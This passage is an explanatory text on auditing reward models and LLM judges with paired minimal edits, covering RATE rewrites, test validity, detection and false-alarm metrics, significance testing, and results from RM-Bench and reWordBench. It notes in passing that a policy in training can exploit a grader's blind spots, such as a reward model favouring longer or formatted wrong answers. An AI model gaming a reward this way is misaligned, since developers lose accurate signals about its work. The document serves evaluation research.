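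They tested RATE on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the film-review experiment, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and gradually increased the share of misspelt words. As the share grew, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of the original reviews' average scores both moved further below zero, while RATE stayed near zero. In a second experiment, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. They then selected the reviews so that the longer ones were increasingly positive. This distorted the simple comparison strongly and the single-rewrite estimate slightly, while RATE stayed steady.

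On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models was designed to reduce several biases of another, including a preference for long answers. It appeared to have improved less under RATE than under the simple comparison. Nobody knows the true effects, so these results show only that the choice of method matters. RATE cost only about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews at the prices of the time.

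The first assumption is doubtful for many defects. In He and colleagues' ratings, removing a trait with a plain instruction caused more unintended change than adding one, so the direction of the edit can matter. The problem is probably worse for factual errors. A model told to insert one mistake may insert exactly one, but when told to make the answer correct, it may fix every mistake it finds. The second rewrite could then be better than the original, and RATE would overstate the single mistake's effect on the reward. RATE is better suited to tone, length and style.

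RATE also fails if the first rewrite leaves the attribute in place, because both rewrites then have it and it appears not to affect the reward model's score even if it does. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which uses a similar edit-and-undo procedure to test models' editing, warns that a trivial first edit may be easy to reverse. It also notes that an instruction such as "improve the writing style" has no unique opposite. Reber and colleagues found a related problem with answers that have no clear sentiment. One answer asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes "so that they're always the same size", and after two rewrites the clothes were "annoyingly the same size".

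Although RATE estimates an average, its design can also improve individual test pairs. A suite can pair the once-rewritten answer with the twice-rewritten one, so that both have been through the rewriter. Each pair will still have some unwanted differences, because the rewriter won't make exactly the same changes each time.

### Is the pair a valid test?

Even a clean edit can make a bad test if the tester expects the wrong change in score. Ludwick and Hsiao use the word "recipe" for an edit together with its expected effect on the score, and they set three conditions for a valid test case:

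- The recipe fits what the grader is meant to measure ($A$). A recipe that expects a lower score for switching to the 12-hour clock fails this condition if the grader measures correctness.
- The text carries out the edit ($Z$). A model asked for a wrong arrival time might write 3:45 pm, which is still right.
- The expected relation holds in this case ($I$). Deleting the working should usually lower a score for completeness, but not if the user asked for the time and nothing else.

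A case is valid ($J$) only if all three hold, so its probability is a product:

$$P(J) = P(A) \times P(Z \mid A) \times P(I \mid A, Z)$$

Each factor covers only the cases that met the earlier conditions. If a generator produces 1,000 pairs and 90% pass at each stage, 900 have a suitable recipe, 810 of those carry out the edit, and 729 of those are valid. Only 57% of the cases from Ludwick and Hsiao's own generator were valid.

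Invalid pairs can make a good grader look bad. In Delcourt and colleagues' study of software diagrams, 271 of the 1,000 pairs were invalid. A perfect grader would pass the 729 valid pairs and, by luck, about half of the invalid ones. Its pass rate would be about 86%, and the invalid pairs would account for all of the missing 14%.

Ludwick and Hsiao checked the conditions with three separate runs of GPT-5.2, taking the majority vote on each question. One set of votes covered the recipe and the grader's specification, and another covered the actual texts, which makes it easier to tell whether a bad case comes from a bad idea or poor execution. They didn't compare the votes with human judgments, so the panel's error rate is unknown.

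The first condition has to be checked for each grader. For example, small spelling and grammar mistakes were neutral edits in Dycke and Gurevych's test of reasoning, but they would be defects for a grader of fluency.

The expected result of some edits also depends on the case. For example, adding a sentence about the size of the budget to a summary of a council meeting should lower its score for concision. The edit should raise the score for coverage if the budget was important and the summary had left it out, but should not change that score if the figure was already there. The tester can therefore use one expected concision result for the whole recipe but has to check coverage case by case. If the grader gives a single score for overall quality and the instructions don't specify how to weigh brevity against completeness, the pair has no clear right answer and should be left out of the suite.

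### Flawed originals

An edit intended to make an answer worse can improve it if the answer was already wrong. Suppose the correct arrival time is 15:45 and the edit moves the stated time ten minutes earlier. This makes a correct answer wrong, but it also changes a wrong answer of 15:55 to the correct time. A grader that gives the edited answer a higher score is then right, but the suite records a failure.

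Rewrites aimed at style can have the same effect. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks "Why are waves always on land?" and the rewriter had to add an invitation to say which type of wave the user meant. The original answer ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which the rewriter replaced with the invitation. The reward rose by 2.47. Deleting a similar invitation from a better answer lowered the reward by only 0.31. The invitation may have been worth more in the first answer, but much of the larger gain could have come from removing the question about the moon.

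RATE can reduce this kind of error. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, an assistant says that it doesn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asks what it means. GPT-4o was asked to make the reply more positive, but it also explained the term, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o then removed the positive tone, it kept the explanation, and the reward fell only to 0.094. RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives an effect of 0.014 for tone. Comparing the first rewrite with the original reply gives 0.031, more than twice as much.

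Defect pairs are safer to build from answers known to be sound, as Zhu and colleagues did with their tested functions. If only flawed answers are available, the test may need a weaker requirement. For example, a verifier that gives 0 to a wrong arrival time of 13:00 can't give a lower score to the altered answer, 12:50, so the test can require only that the score doesn't rise.

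## How is a grader scored on a set of pairs?

Running a grader on a suite produces two scores for each pair, which testers can summarize in several ways. The choice of summary can change which of two graders looks better. The table shows invented margins (the sound answer's score minus the faulty one's) for two graders on the same four defect pairs.

| Added fault | Grader A's margin | Grader B's margin |
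|---|---|---|
| Wrong arrival time | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Missing arrival time | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Journey given as 95 hours | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Made-up platform number | −1.0 | 0.5 |

### Detection rate, mean margin and bias strength

For $n$ defect pairs with margins $m_1$ to $m_n$, the two simplest measures are:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } m_i > 0}{n}, \qquad \text{mean margin} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

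Grader A has a detection rate of 75% and a mean margin of 2.75. Grader B has a detection rate of 100% and a mean margin of 0.5. A has the higher mean because its large margins on three pairs outweigh its failure on the fourth, where it scores the answer with a made-up platform number above the sound one. A policy in training could learn to exploit that failure. *HERALD* reports a real case in which the reward with the larger mean margin failed on 3.4% of questions, while the one with the smaller mean margin failed on none.

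The detection rate has the opposite weakness, because it treats a margin of 0.01 the same as a margin of 5. A detection rate of 50% can also mean that the grader detects nothing, because a grader that gave random decimal scores would score the faulty answer lower about half the time.

Mean margins are hard to compare between graders. Multiplying all of a grader's scores by ten multiplies its mean margin by ten without changing how it ranks answers. Dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins removes this effect of scale.

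Sometimes the tester wants to know whether a grader favours an attribute, such as bold text, without assuming which answer is better. Wang and colleagues, who searched for biases in reward models, define bias strength as the mean difference in reward between answers with and without the attribute $A$:

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \left[ R(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - R(x, y_{\text{without } A}) \right]$$

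The average covers all prompts $x$ and all pairs of answers to each prompt. The attribute may be a good one, so a positive value isn't necessarily a flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge compare the same pairs. They called an attribute a bias only if the reward model favoured it and the judge preferred answers without it.

Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. If bold text adds 2 points to half the answers and removes 2 from the rest, the bias strength is zero even though every score has changed. The average also depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues' reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mix of prompts.

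The false-alarm rate doesn't have the cancellation problem, because it ignores the direction of the change. With a noise tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it is:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{number of invariance pairs with } |s(\text{reworded}) - s(\text{sound})| > \varepsilon}{\text{number of invariance pairs}}$$

Counting the pairs whose score changes by more than the tolerance treats a change just above the tolerance the same as a huge one, so the average size of the change is worth reporting too.

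### Why detection needs false alarms beside it

Many judges flag an answer as faulty or pass it, rather than giving it a score. Suppose a judge sees 100 sound answers and a faulty copy of each, one at a time. In 50 pairs it flags both answers, in 25 only the faulty one, in 5 only the sound one, and in 20 neither. It flags 75% of the faulty answers, but also 55% of the sound ones.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, uses a measure called paired discrimination that takes both into account:

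$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

Here $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty answer, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flags only the sound one. In the example, $\Delta$ is (25 − 5)/100 = 0.20, which is also the difference between 75% and 55%. If a judge flags every answer, $\Delta$ is zero.

Ghafouri planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with a simulated medical records system. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the sound runs. When an error left the final answer unchanged, the judges received identical text for both members of the pair, so their discrimination had to be near zero, and it was −0.01. The share of faulty runs they flagged would still have made them look moderately good.

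The table shows results for four of Ghafouri's judges when they saw the full record of each run.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 |

The judge that flagged the most faulty runs ranks third of the four on discrimination. (The difference between the first two columns doesn't exactly match the third, presumably because each sound run counts once for every faulty copy made from it.) Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B tie on discrimination but make different mistakes, so the two flag rates are worth reporting separately.

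False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If a share $\pi$ of answers is faulty, and the judge flags a share $D$ of the faulty answers and a share $F$ of the sound ones, then:

$$\text{share of warnings that are correct} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi) F}$$

If $D$ is 90% and $F$ is 5%, 95% of warnings are correct when half the answers in a suite are faulty, but only 15% are correct when 1% of the answers are faulty. Ghafouri estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct at a fault rate of 1%, and 63% at 5%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 LLM evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, reports that even at a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms can far outnumber real failures when those failures are rare.

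### Did the grader find the planted fault?

Some judges write a list of complaints instead of giving a verdict. The usual measure for them is the kill ratio:

$$\text{kill ratio} = \frac{\text{faulty answers in which a complaint matches the planted fault}}{\text{all faulty answers}}$$

A long list of complaints can match the planted fault by luck. If each complaint independently has a 10% chance of matching, a judge that makes one complaint gets a kill ratio of 10%, and a judge that makes 20 gets $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. This probably raised the kill ratio of GPT-5-mini, which made many unfounded complaints in the study by Delcourt and colleagues. About 14% of the matches that the study's automatic matching reported in a hand-labelled sample were also wrong. An auditor can estimate how much of the kill ratio could be luck by comparing the judge's complaints about the *sound* answer with the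 description of the planted fault. The sound answer doesn't contain that fault, so the rate of matches is the rate of accidental ones.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, applies a similar control to single steps of a solution. A judge gets credit only if it flags the step with the planted defect and doesn't flag the same step without the defect.

A simple verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the text of both standards, caught 43 of 48 faults under this rule and the same number when any complaint counted. But it also complained about 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard, though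 never because it thought the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate on these answers is therefore 46% if any complaint counts and zero if only complaints about an outdated standard count.

Shah and colleagues also reused each faulty answer with the question's date moved back to when the old standard was still in force. In a pilot, this showed that an open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date.

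Scoring judges by their verdicts can rank them differently from scoring them by the faults they find. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared two versions of a judge that checks research claims, one with a calculator and one without. On the 447 items that both completed, the version with the calculator found more of the planted faults (318 of 484, against 307) but gave fewer correct verdicts (383, against 415).

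Apparent false alarms are worth checking by hand, because the answer assumed to be sound may contain another error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided a planted false claim. Of these, 22 contained a different real error, two were mislabelled and one was unclear.

A judge can also identify an error in its explanation and still pass the run. Ghafouri read 40 cases in which a judge had passed a run containing a misreported medical value. In nine, the explanation stated that the value contradicted the record. If developers use only the verdict, these nine are misses.

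### Contrast consistency

The measures so far treat each pair separately. A suite may instead contain several edits of one answer, such as a wrong time, a missing time and a harmless change of clock format. For such a suite, a tester can use contrast consistency, as Gardner and colleagues did:

$$\text{contrast consistency} = \frac{\text{sets with every member right}}{\text{all sets}}$$

Consistency is a demanding standard because a grader must get every member of a set right. If it has an independent 90% chance of being right on each member, it gets a whole set of five right with probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. The figure is 81% for two members and 35% for ten, so consistency scores are comparable only between suites with sets of similar size. They also don't show which members the grader got wrong.

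Real errors are rarely independent. If a grader gets each member of a five-member set right 90% of the time, its consistency could be as high as 90% if all the errors fall in the same sets, or as low as 50% if no set has more than one. Comparing the actual consistency with the figure expected from independent errors can show how a system fails. Gardner and colleagues tested a grammatical parser on sentences in which a phrase could attach to either of two words, and on edited versions in which the other attachment was correct. The parser got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions right. Independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3%, because the parser tended to choose the same attachment in both versions and so got one of them wrong.

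### Ties, coarse scales and order

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 will often give both answers the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on ordinary preference pairs, not minimal ones. Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in another 42.5%. Its accuracy is therefore 50.1% if ties count as wrong, 92.6% if they count as right, and about 71% if each tie gets half credit, the rule Wang and colleagues use for their LLM judge.

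For a defect pair, a tie is a failure because a policy gets the same reward with or without the fault. Preferring the faulty answer is worse because the policy then gets more reward with the fault than without it. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately keeps these two failures distinct.

Some ties result from rounding. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and a judge usually reports only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the expected score instead:

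$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{s} s \cdot P(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives a sound answer a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 10, and gives a faulty one a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 9 for both, but the expected scores are 9.4 and 7.8, which shows that the judge detected the fault. A policy trained on the most likely scores would still get the same reward for both answers, so an audit should use whichever kind of score the developers use.

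Changing the scale can also change the results. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on thirteen number scales, and the researchers converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Moving from a five-point scale to one from 0 to 10 lowered the mean score on one benchmark by 4.1 points and raised it on another by 0.3. Converting two judges' scores to the same range therefore doesn't make their margins comparable.

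Judges that compare two answers side by side can show position bias, a preference for whichever answer is in a particular place, which Shah and colleagues list among the known faults of LLM judges. A judge that always chooses the first answer would detect 100% of faults if the sound answer always came first, and about 50% if the order were random. The safest method is to present every pair in both orders and require the judge to choose the sound answer both times. Under this rule, the judge that always chooses the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. If the choice changes with the order, the tester can record a tie.

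### Random variation and the noise tolerance

When Ghafouri repeated a sample of the LLM judgments, 93.4% of the verdicts were the same. In an invariance test, about 6.6% of such a judge's verdicts would change even if none of the edits had any effect. In *From Prose to Properties*, the judge without a calculator gave the same verdict in all five runs on 396 of 504 items, and the one with a calculator did so on only 259. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero doesn't solve the problem, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026).

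*MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, therefore runs the judge several times on each original before testing any edits. The most common verdict or the mean score becomes the baseline, and the disagreement between runs shows the level of noise. A tester can use the same repeated runs to set a tolerance:

1. Score each original answer several times, with the settings that the developers will use.
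2. Calculate the absolute difference between pairs of scores for the same text.
3. Set $\varepsilon$ to the smallest value that covers at least 95% of these differences.
4. Count an invariance pair as a false alarm only if its difference is larger than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the scores differ by 0 points in 150 of 200 repeated comparisons, by 1 point in 44 and by 2 points in 6. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$ covers 97% of them, so about 3% of harmless edits should exceed it by chance. Only a false-alarm rate clearly above 3% is evidence that the edits affect the scores. The tester should fix $\varepsilon$ before looking at the results for the edited answers, since a large enough tolerance can make any grader pass.

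Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise. If one score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $k$ scores each has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. Scoring each answer nine times instead of once cuts the noise to a third.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a tolerance based on repeated runs would be zero. The tester therefore has to decide how large a difference matters, and can judge this by how much rewards vary among the policy's own answers to a prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a bias of 0.1 is trivial if the standard deviation is 2 but large if it is 0.1.

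### Is the result more than chance?

Because the two members of a pair share a prompt and most of their text, a test should compare them directly and not treat them as two unrelated groups. For pass-or-fail results, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases that changed. It can compare a judge's verdicts on sound and faulty answers, or two graders' results on the same pairs. If nothing but chance is at work, a change in either direction is equally likely. When all $k$ changes go the same way, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance) is:

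$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. As Shah and colleagues point out, a comparison on 24 pairs therefore needs at least six such changes to reach the usual 5% threshold. With fewer, the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the graders are equally good.

Numerical scores contain more information. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use a sign-flip test on paired differences. The tester calculates the difference for each pair, then randomly reverses the signs of some of the differences and recalculates the test statistic, which is based on their average. After $B$ rounds, if $c$ of them gave a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

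$$p = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 9,999 rounds and 49 such results, $p$ is $(49 + 1)/(9{,}999 + 1) = 0.005$. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which a finite number of rounds can't justify.

A tiny effect can pass this test if there are enough pairs. With 10,000 pairs, an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be highly significant. Zang and colleagues therefore require both a low p-value and an effect larger than a threshold chosen in advance.

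Several pairs often come from one prompt, and a grader's results on them are not independent. Suppose a suite has ten pairs for each of 60 prompts and a grader detects 80% of the faults. Treating the 600 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the grader either detects all ten faults for a prompt or misses all ten, there are only 60 independent results, and the margin of error is about 10 points.

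Resampling by prompt handles this. A program draws 60 prompts at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and includes all the pairs for each prompt drawn. It recalculates the detection rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ghafouri resampled 162 tasks 10,000 times. The range reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the tester's choice of edits or the judge's variation between runs.

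### Testing many defect types

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a grader on 20 defect types, with a separate test for each. Even if the versions are equally good on every type, there is a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) that at least one p-value falls below 0.05, assuming the tests are independent. Two common corrections address this in different ways.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. Wang and colleagues applied it when validating their candidate biases, accepting that they might miss some real ones. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict after the first test. It compares the smallest of $L$ p-values with $0.05/L$, the next with $0.05/(L-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

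The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{L} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as findings. Suppose ten tests give 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 and five values above 0.1. The first two are findings under Bonferroni and Holm. The first five are findings under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fifth value, 0.024, is below 0.025. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for weaknesses that someone will check later, and Zang and colleagues use a version of it for their ten types of edit. Bonferroni or Holm is safer if a single false finding would be a serious problem.

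Correcting for multiple tests can change a conclusion. In one of Shah and colleagues' comparisons, eight of Claude Opus 4.5's results changed, all in the same direction. The p-value is 0.008 before correction and 0.062 after Holm's correction for twelve tests.

### What zero failures can show

A grader that passes every pair may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

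$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 4.9% for 60 cases and about 0.50% for *HERALD*'s 593 questions. A grader that fails one time in 25 could therefore quite easily pass all 60 cases. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 cases. Dividing 3 by $n$ gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember.

Here too, $n$ is the number of independent cases. Ten pairs from each of 60 prompts count as 600 cases only if the results within a prompt are independent. The bound also applies only to prompts and edits like those in the suite, so a grader's perfect record on pairs with wrong arrival times gives no bound for made-up platform numbers.

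### Results by defect type

An overall detection rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of defect:

$$D_{\text{overall}} = \sum_t w_t D_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the detection rate for type $t$, and $w_t$ is that type's share of the suite. In Delcourt and colleagues' study, the detection rate was 62.3% for the hardest type and 97.8% for the easiest. The same judges would score 80% on a suite with equal numbers of each, 94% on one with nine easy faults for every hard one, and 66% on one with the reverse mix.

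In an extreme case from Ghafouri's results, the medical benchmark's own rule-based grader detected 91% of the planted errors. It caught every error of seven types but missed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. It scored 91% because skipped checks made up only 9% of the suite. If they had made up half, it would have scored 50%.

Giving every type equal weight avoids accidents of this kind, but a common or dangerous fault then counts no more than a trivial one. Weighting by how often each fault appears in the policy's answers is better for estimating current performance, but those frequencies can change during training as the policy learns which faults the grader misses. The lowest rate for any single type is therefore worth reporting next to the average, along with the number of cases it is based on. Ghafouri also rated each error by its potential harm.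 MedGemma 27B, a medical model, flagged 78% of faulty runs overall but missed four of the nine in which a drug dose was ten times too high.

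## What have pair tests found in learned reward models?

Pair tests have exposed two main weaknesses in learned reward models. Many models score a wrong answer above a right one because it is longer or better formatted. Many also favor the right answer by a smaller margin, or switch to the wrong one, after edits that shouldn't matter. The first weakness is much smaller in the best newer models. The evidence on the second is harder to interpret, because most suites that test for it never deliberately add an error to an answer.

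### Right answers against subtly wrong ones

Older benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model could choose correctly just by recognizing the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

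Only about a tenth of the suite's pairs were made by planting a fault. For 129 chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer, and people checked that the errors were there. For 529 maths problems and 228 coding problems, Liu and colleagues sampled many answers from GPT-4o and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Two such answers can differ in method and wording as well as in correctness. The remaining 441 pair a refusal with a compliant answer, and their prompts are either harmful or only sound harmful.

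GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting. It then produced a plain-text version of each one and a concise summary. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three groups:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
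| **Right answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The right answer has the stylistic advantage in easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. It scored only 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard code ones.

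A score below 50% means more than an inability to tell the answers apart, which would give about 50%. Suppose the margin between the right and wrong answers is the sum of a part that comes from content, $c$, and a bonus for the richer style, $b$:

$$m_{\text{easy}} = c + b, \qquad m_{\text{normal}} = c, \qquad m_{\text{hard}} = c - b$$

The reward model gets a hard comparison right only if $c$ is larger than $b$. In this simplified picture, the 28-point gap between normal and hard accuracy is the share of cases in which the model scores the better content higher but style reverses the ranking. The 14-point gap between easy and normal accuracy is the share in which the model scores the worse content higher but style corrects the ranking. Real rewards won't separate so neatly into content and style, partly because a concise summary may leave out the error that made the longer answer wrong.

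A reward model can also get high hard accuracy from the opposite bias, a preference for short, plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct apparently had this bias. Its hard accuracy of 69.4% was the best among the top 20 models, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5%. A reward model that judges content well should have high accuracy in all three groups, with little difference between them.

Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness separately from verbosity, but this didn't solve the problem either. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on the safety questions. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

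### Does RM-Bench predict what a policy learns?

Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the four policies trained on their scores. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat had smaller score drops when a separate benchmark adjusted for length and formatting. This fits the idea that a policy learns its reward model's style preferences, but four pairs is a small sample.

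They also compared benchmark scores with the policies' performance in maths, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench, the older standard benchmark for reward models. The p-values match a sample of twelve, as expected from four policies and three kinds of task, but results from the same policy aren't independent. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers vary less in style. A link between RM-Bench scores and policy performance is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

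### How newer reward models score

Style bias on RM-Bench has since fallen sharply in the best open models. The table combines the 2024 result above with later scores from *Open Rubric System* (2026).

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 46.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6% | 42.1% | 71.9% | 88.9% |
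| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 70.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The last two come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the improvement to better training data. People and language models together selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. In the first stage, the researchers repeatedly looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong, and added them with new labels. Size alone can't explain the gains, because their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5% for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 2024.

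Normal accuracy rose along with hard accuracy, so the best V2 model seems both to judge content better and to rely less on style. It may still have other biases, and an automated search has found some in a Skywork-V2 model.

Hard accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at judging content. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard groups. They then reweighted the data to reduce errors on hard comparisons while accepting more errors on easy ones, and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The new model relied less on style but was no better at telling right responses from wrong ones when their styles matched.

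The reweighting also made the retrained model much worse on safety prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with a further training experiment. A second version, which set separate targets for each subject, raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7, but lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points.

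### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

RM-Bench varies style in only two ways, length and Markdown. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to items from RewardBench, each of which has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The transformations fall into three groups:

- Controlled edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding a random web address.
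- Naturalistic edits imitate noise in real use, such as typing errors, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back.
- Targeted edits apply to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program or changing how a maths solution presents its final answer.

Wu and colleagues usually edited both answers and required only that the better one still scored higher, because an edit such as adding quotation marks around an answer could reasonably lower its score for style. One of the more adversarial edits adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one, which doesn't affect what either program does.

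All ten reward models tested lost accuracy on edited inputs, sometimes falling below 50%. One of the most revealing edits targeted an accidental pattern in RewardBench's maths items, where the better answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the worse answer always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of its original success apparently came from recognizing the format.

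The ranking of the models changed too. Among the seven of the ten models that were classifiers, which output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations left the rankings of answers mostly intact but changed the rewards considerably, which could matter in reinforcement learning because the size of a reward affects the update.

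Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For an answer $y$, a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ and a target score $t$ from the training data, they minimized the average of:

$$(R(x,y) - t)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 10 in the main experiments. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

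| RewardBench subset | Training | Original items | Transformed items | Loss on paraphrases | Loss on other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | consistency | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
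| Safety | consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | consistency | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Training on paraphrases reduced the losses from other edits in all four subsets, but it barely changed the loss from paraphrases in Chat Hard and slightly increased it in Reasoning. Familiarity with paraphrased text therefore can't fully explain the benefit. Nor can extra data, because just adding the paraphrases to the training set helped less.

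The gain came with lower accuracy on the original items in every subset. In Safety, the consistency-trained model was also less accurate on the transformed items. Its drop in accuracy between the original and transformed items was smaller because it started from a lower score. A smaller drop is therefore an improvement only if accuracy on the transformed items does not fall.

Wu and colleagues also got better answers when they used the new reward model to choose the best of 64 samples. An LLM judge preferred the new model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

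### Losing confidence without changing the verdict

A reward model can become much less sure of a preference without reversing it. If its confidence in the better answer falls from 90% to 60%, its accuracy is unchanged. *Reward Auditor*, whose sign-flip test the previous section described, measures these smaller shifts. Zang and colleagues convert each pair of rewards into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and compare it before and after an edit. For the drop $d_i$ in confidence on each item, the size of the effect is:

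$$e = \frac{\text{mean of } d_i}{\text{standard deviation of } d_i}$$

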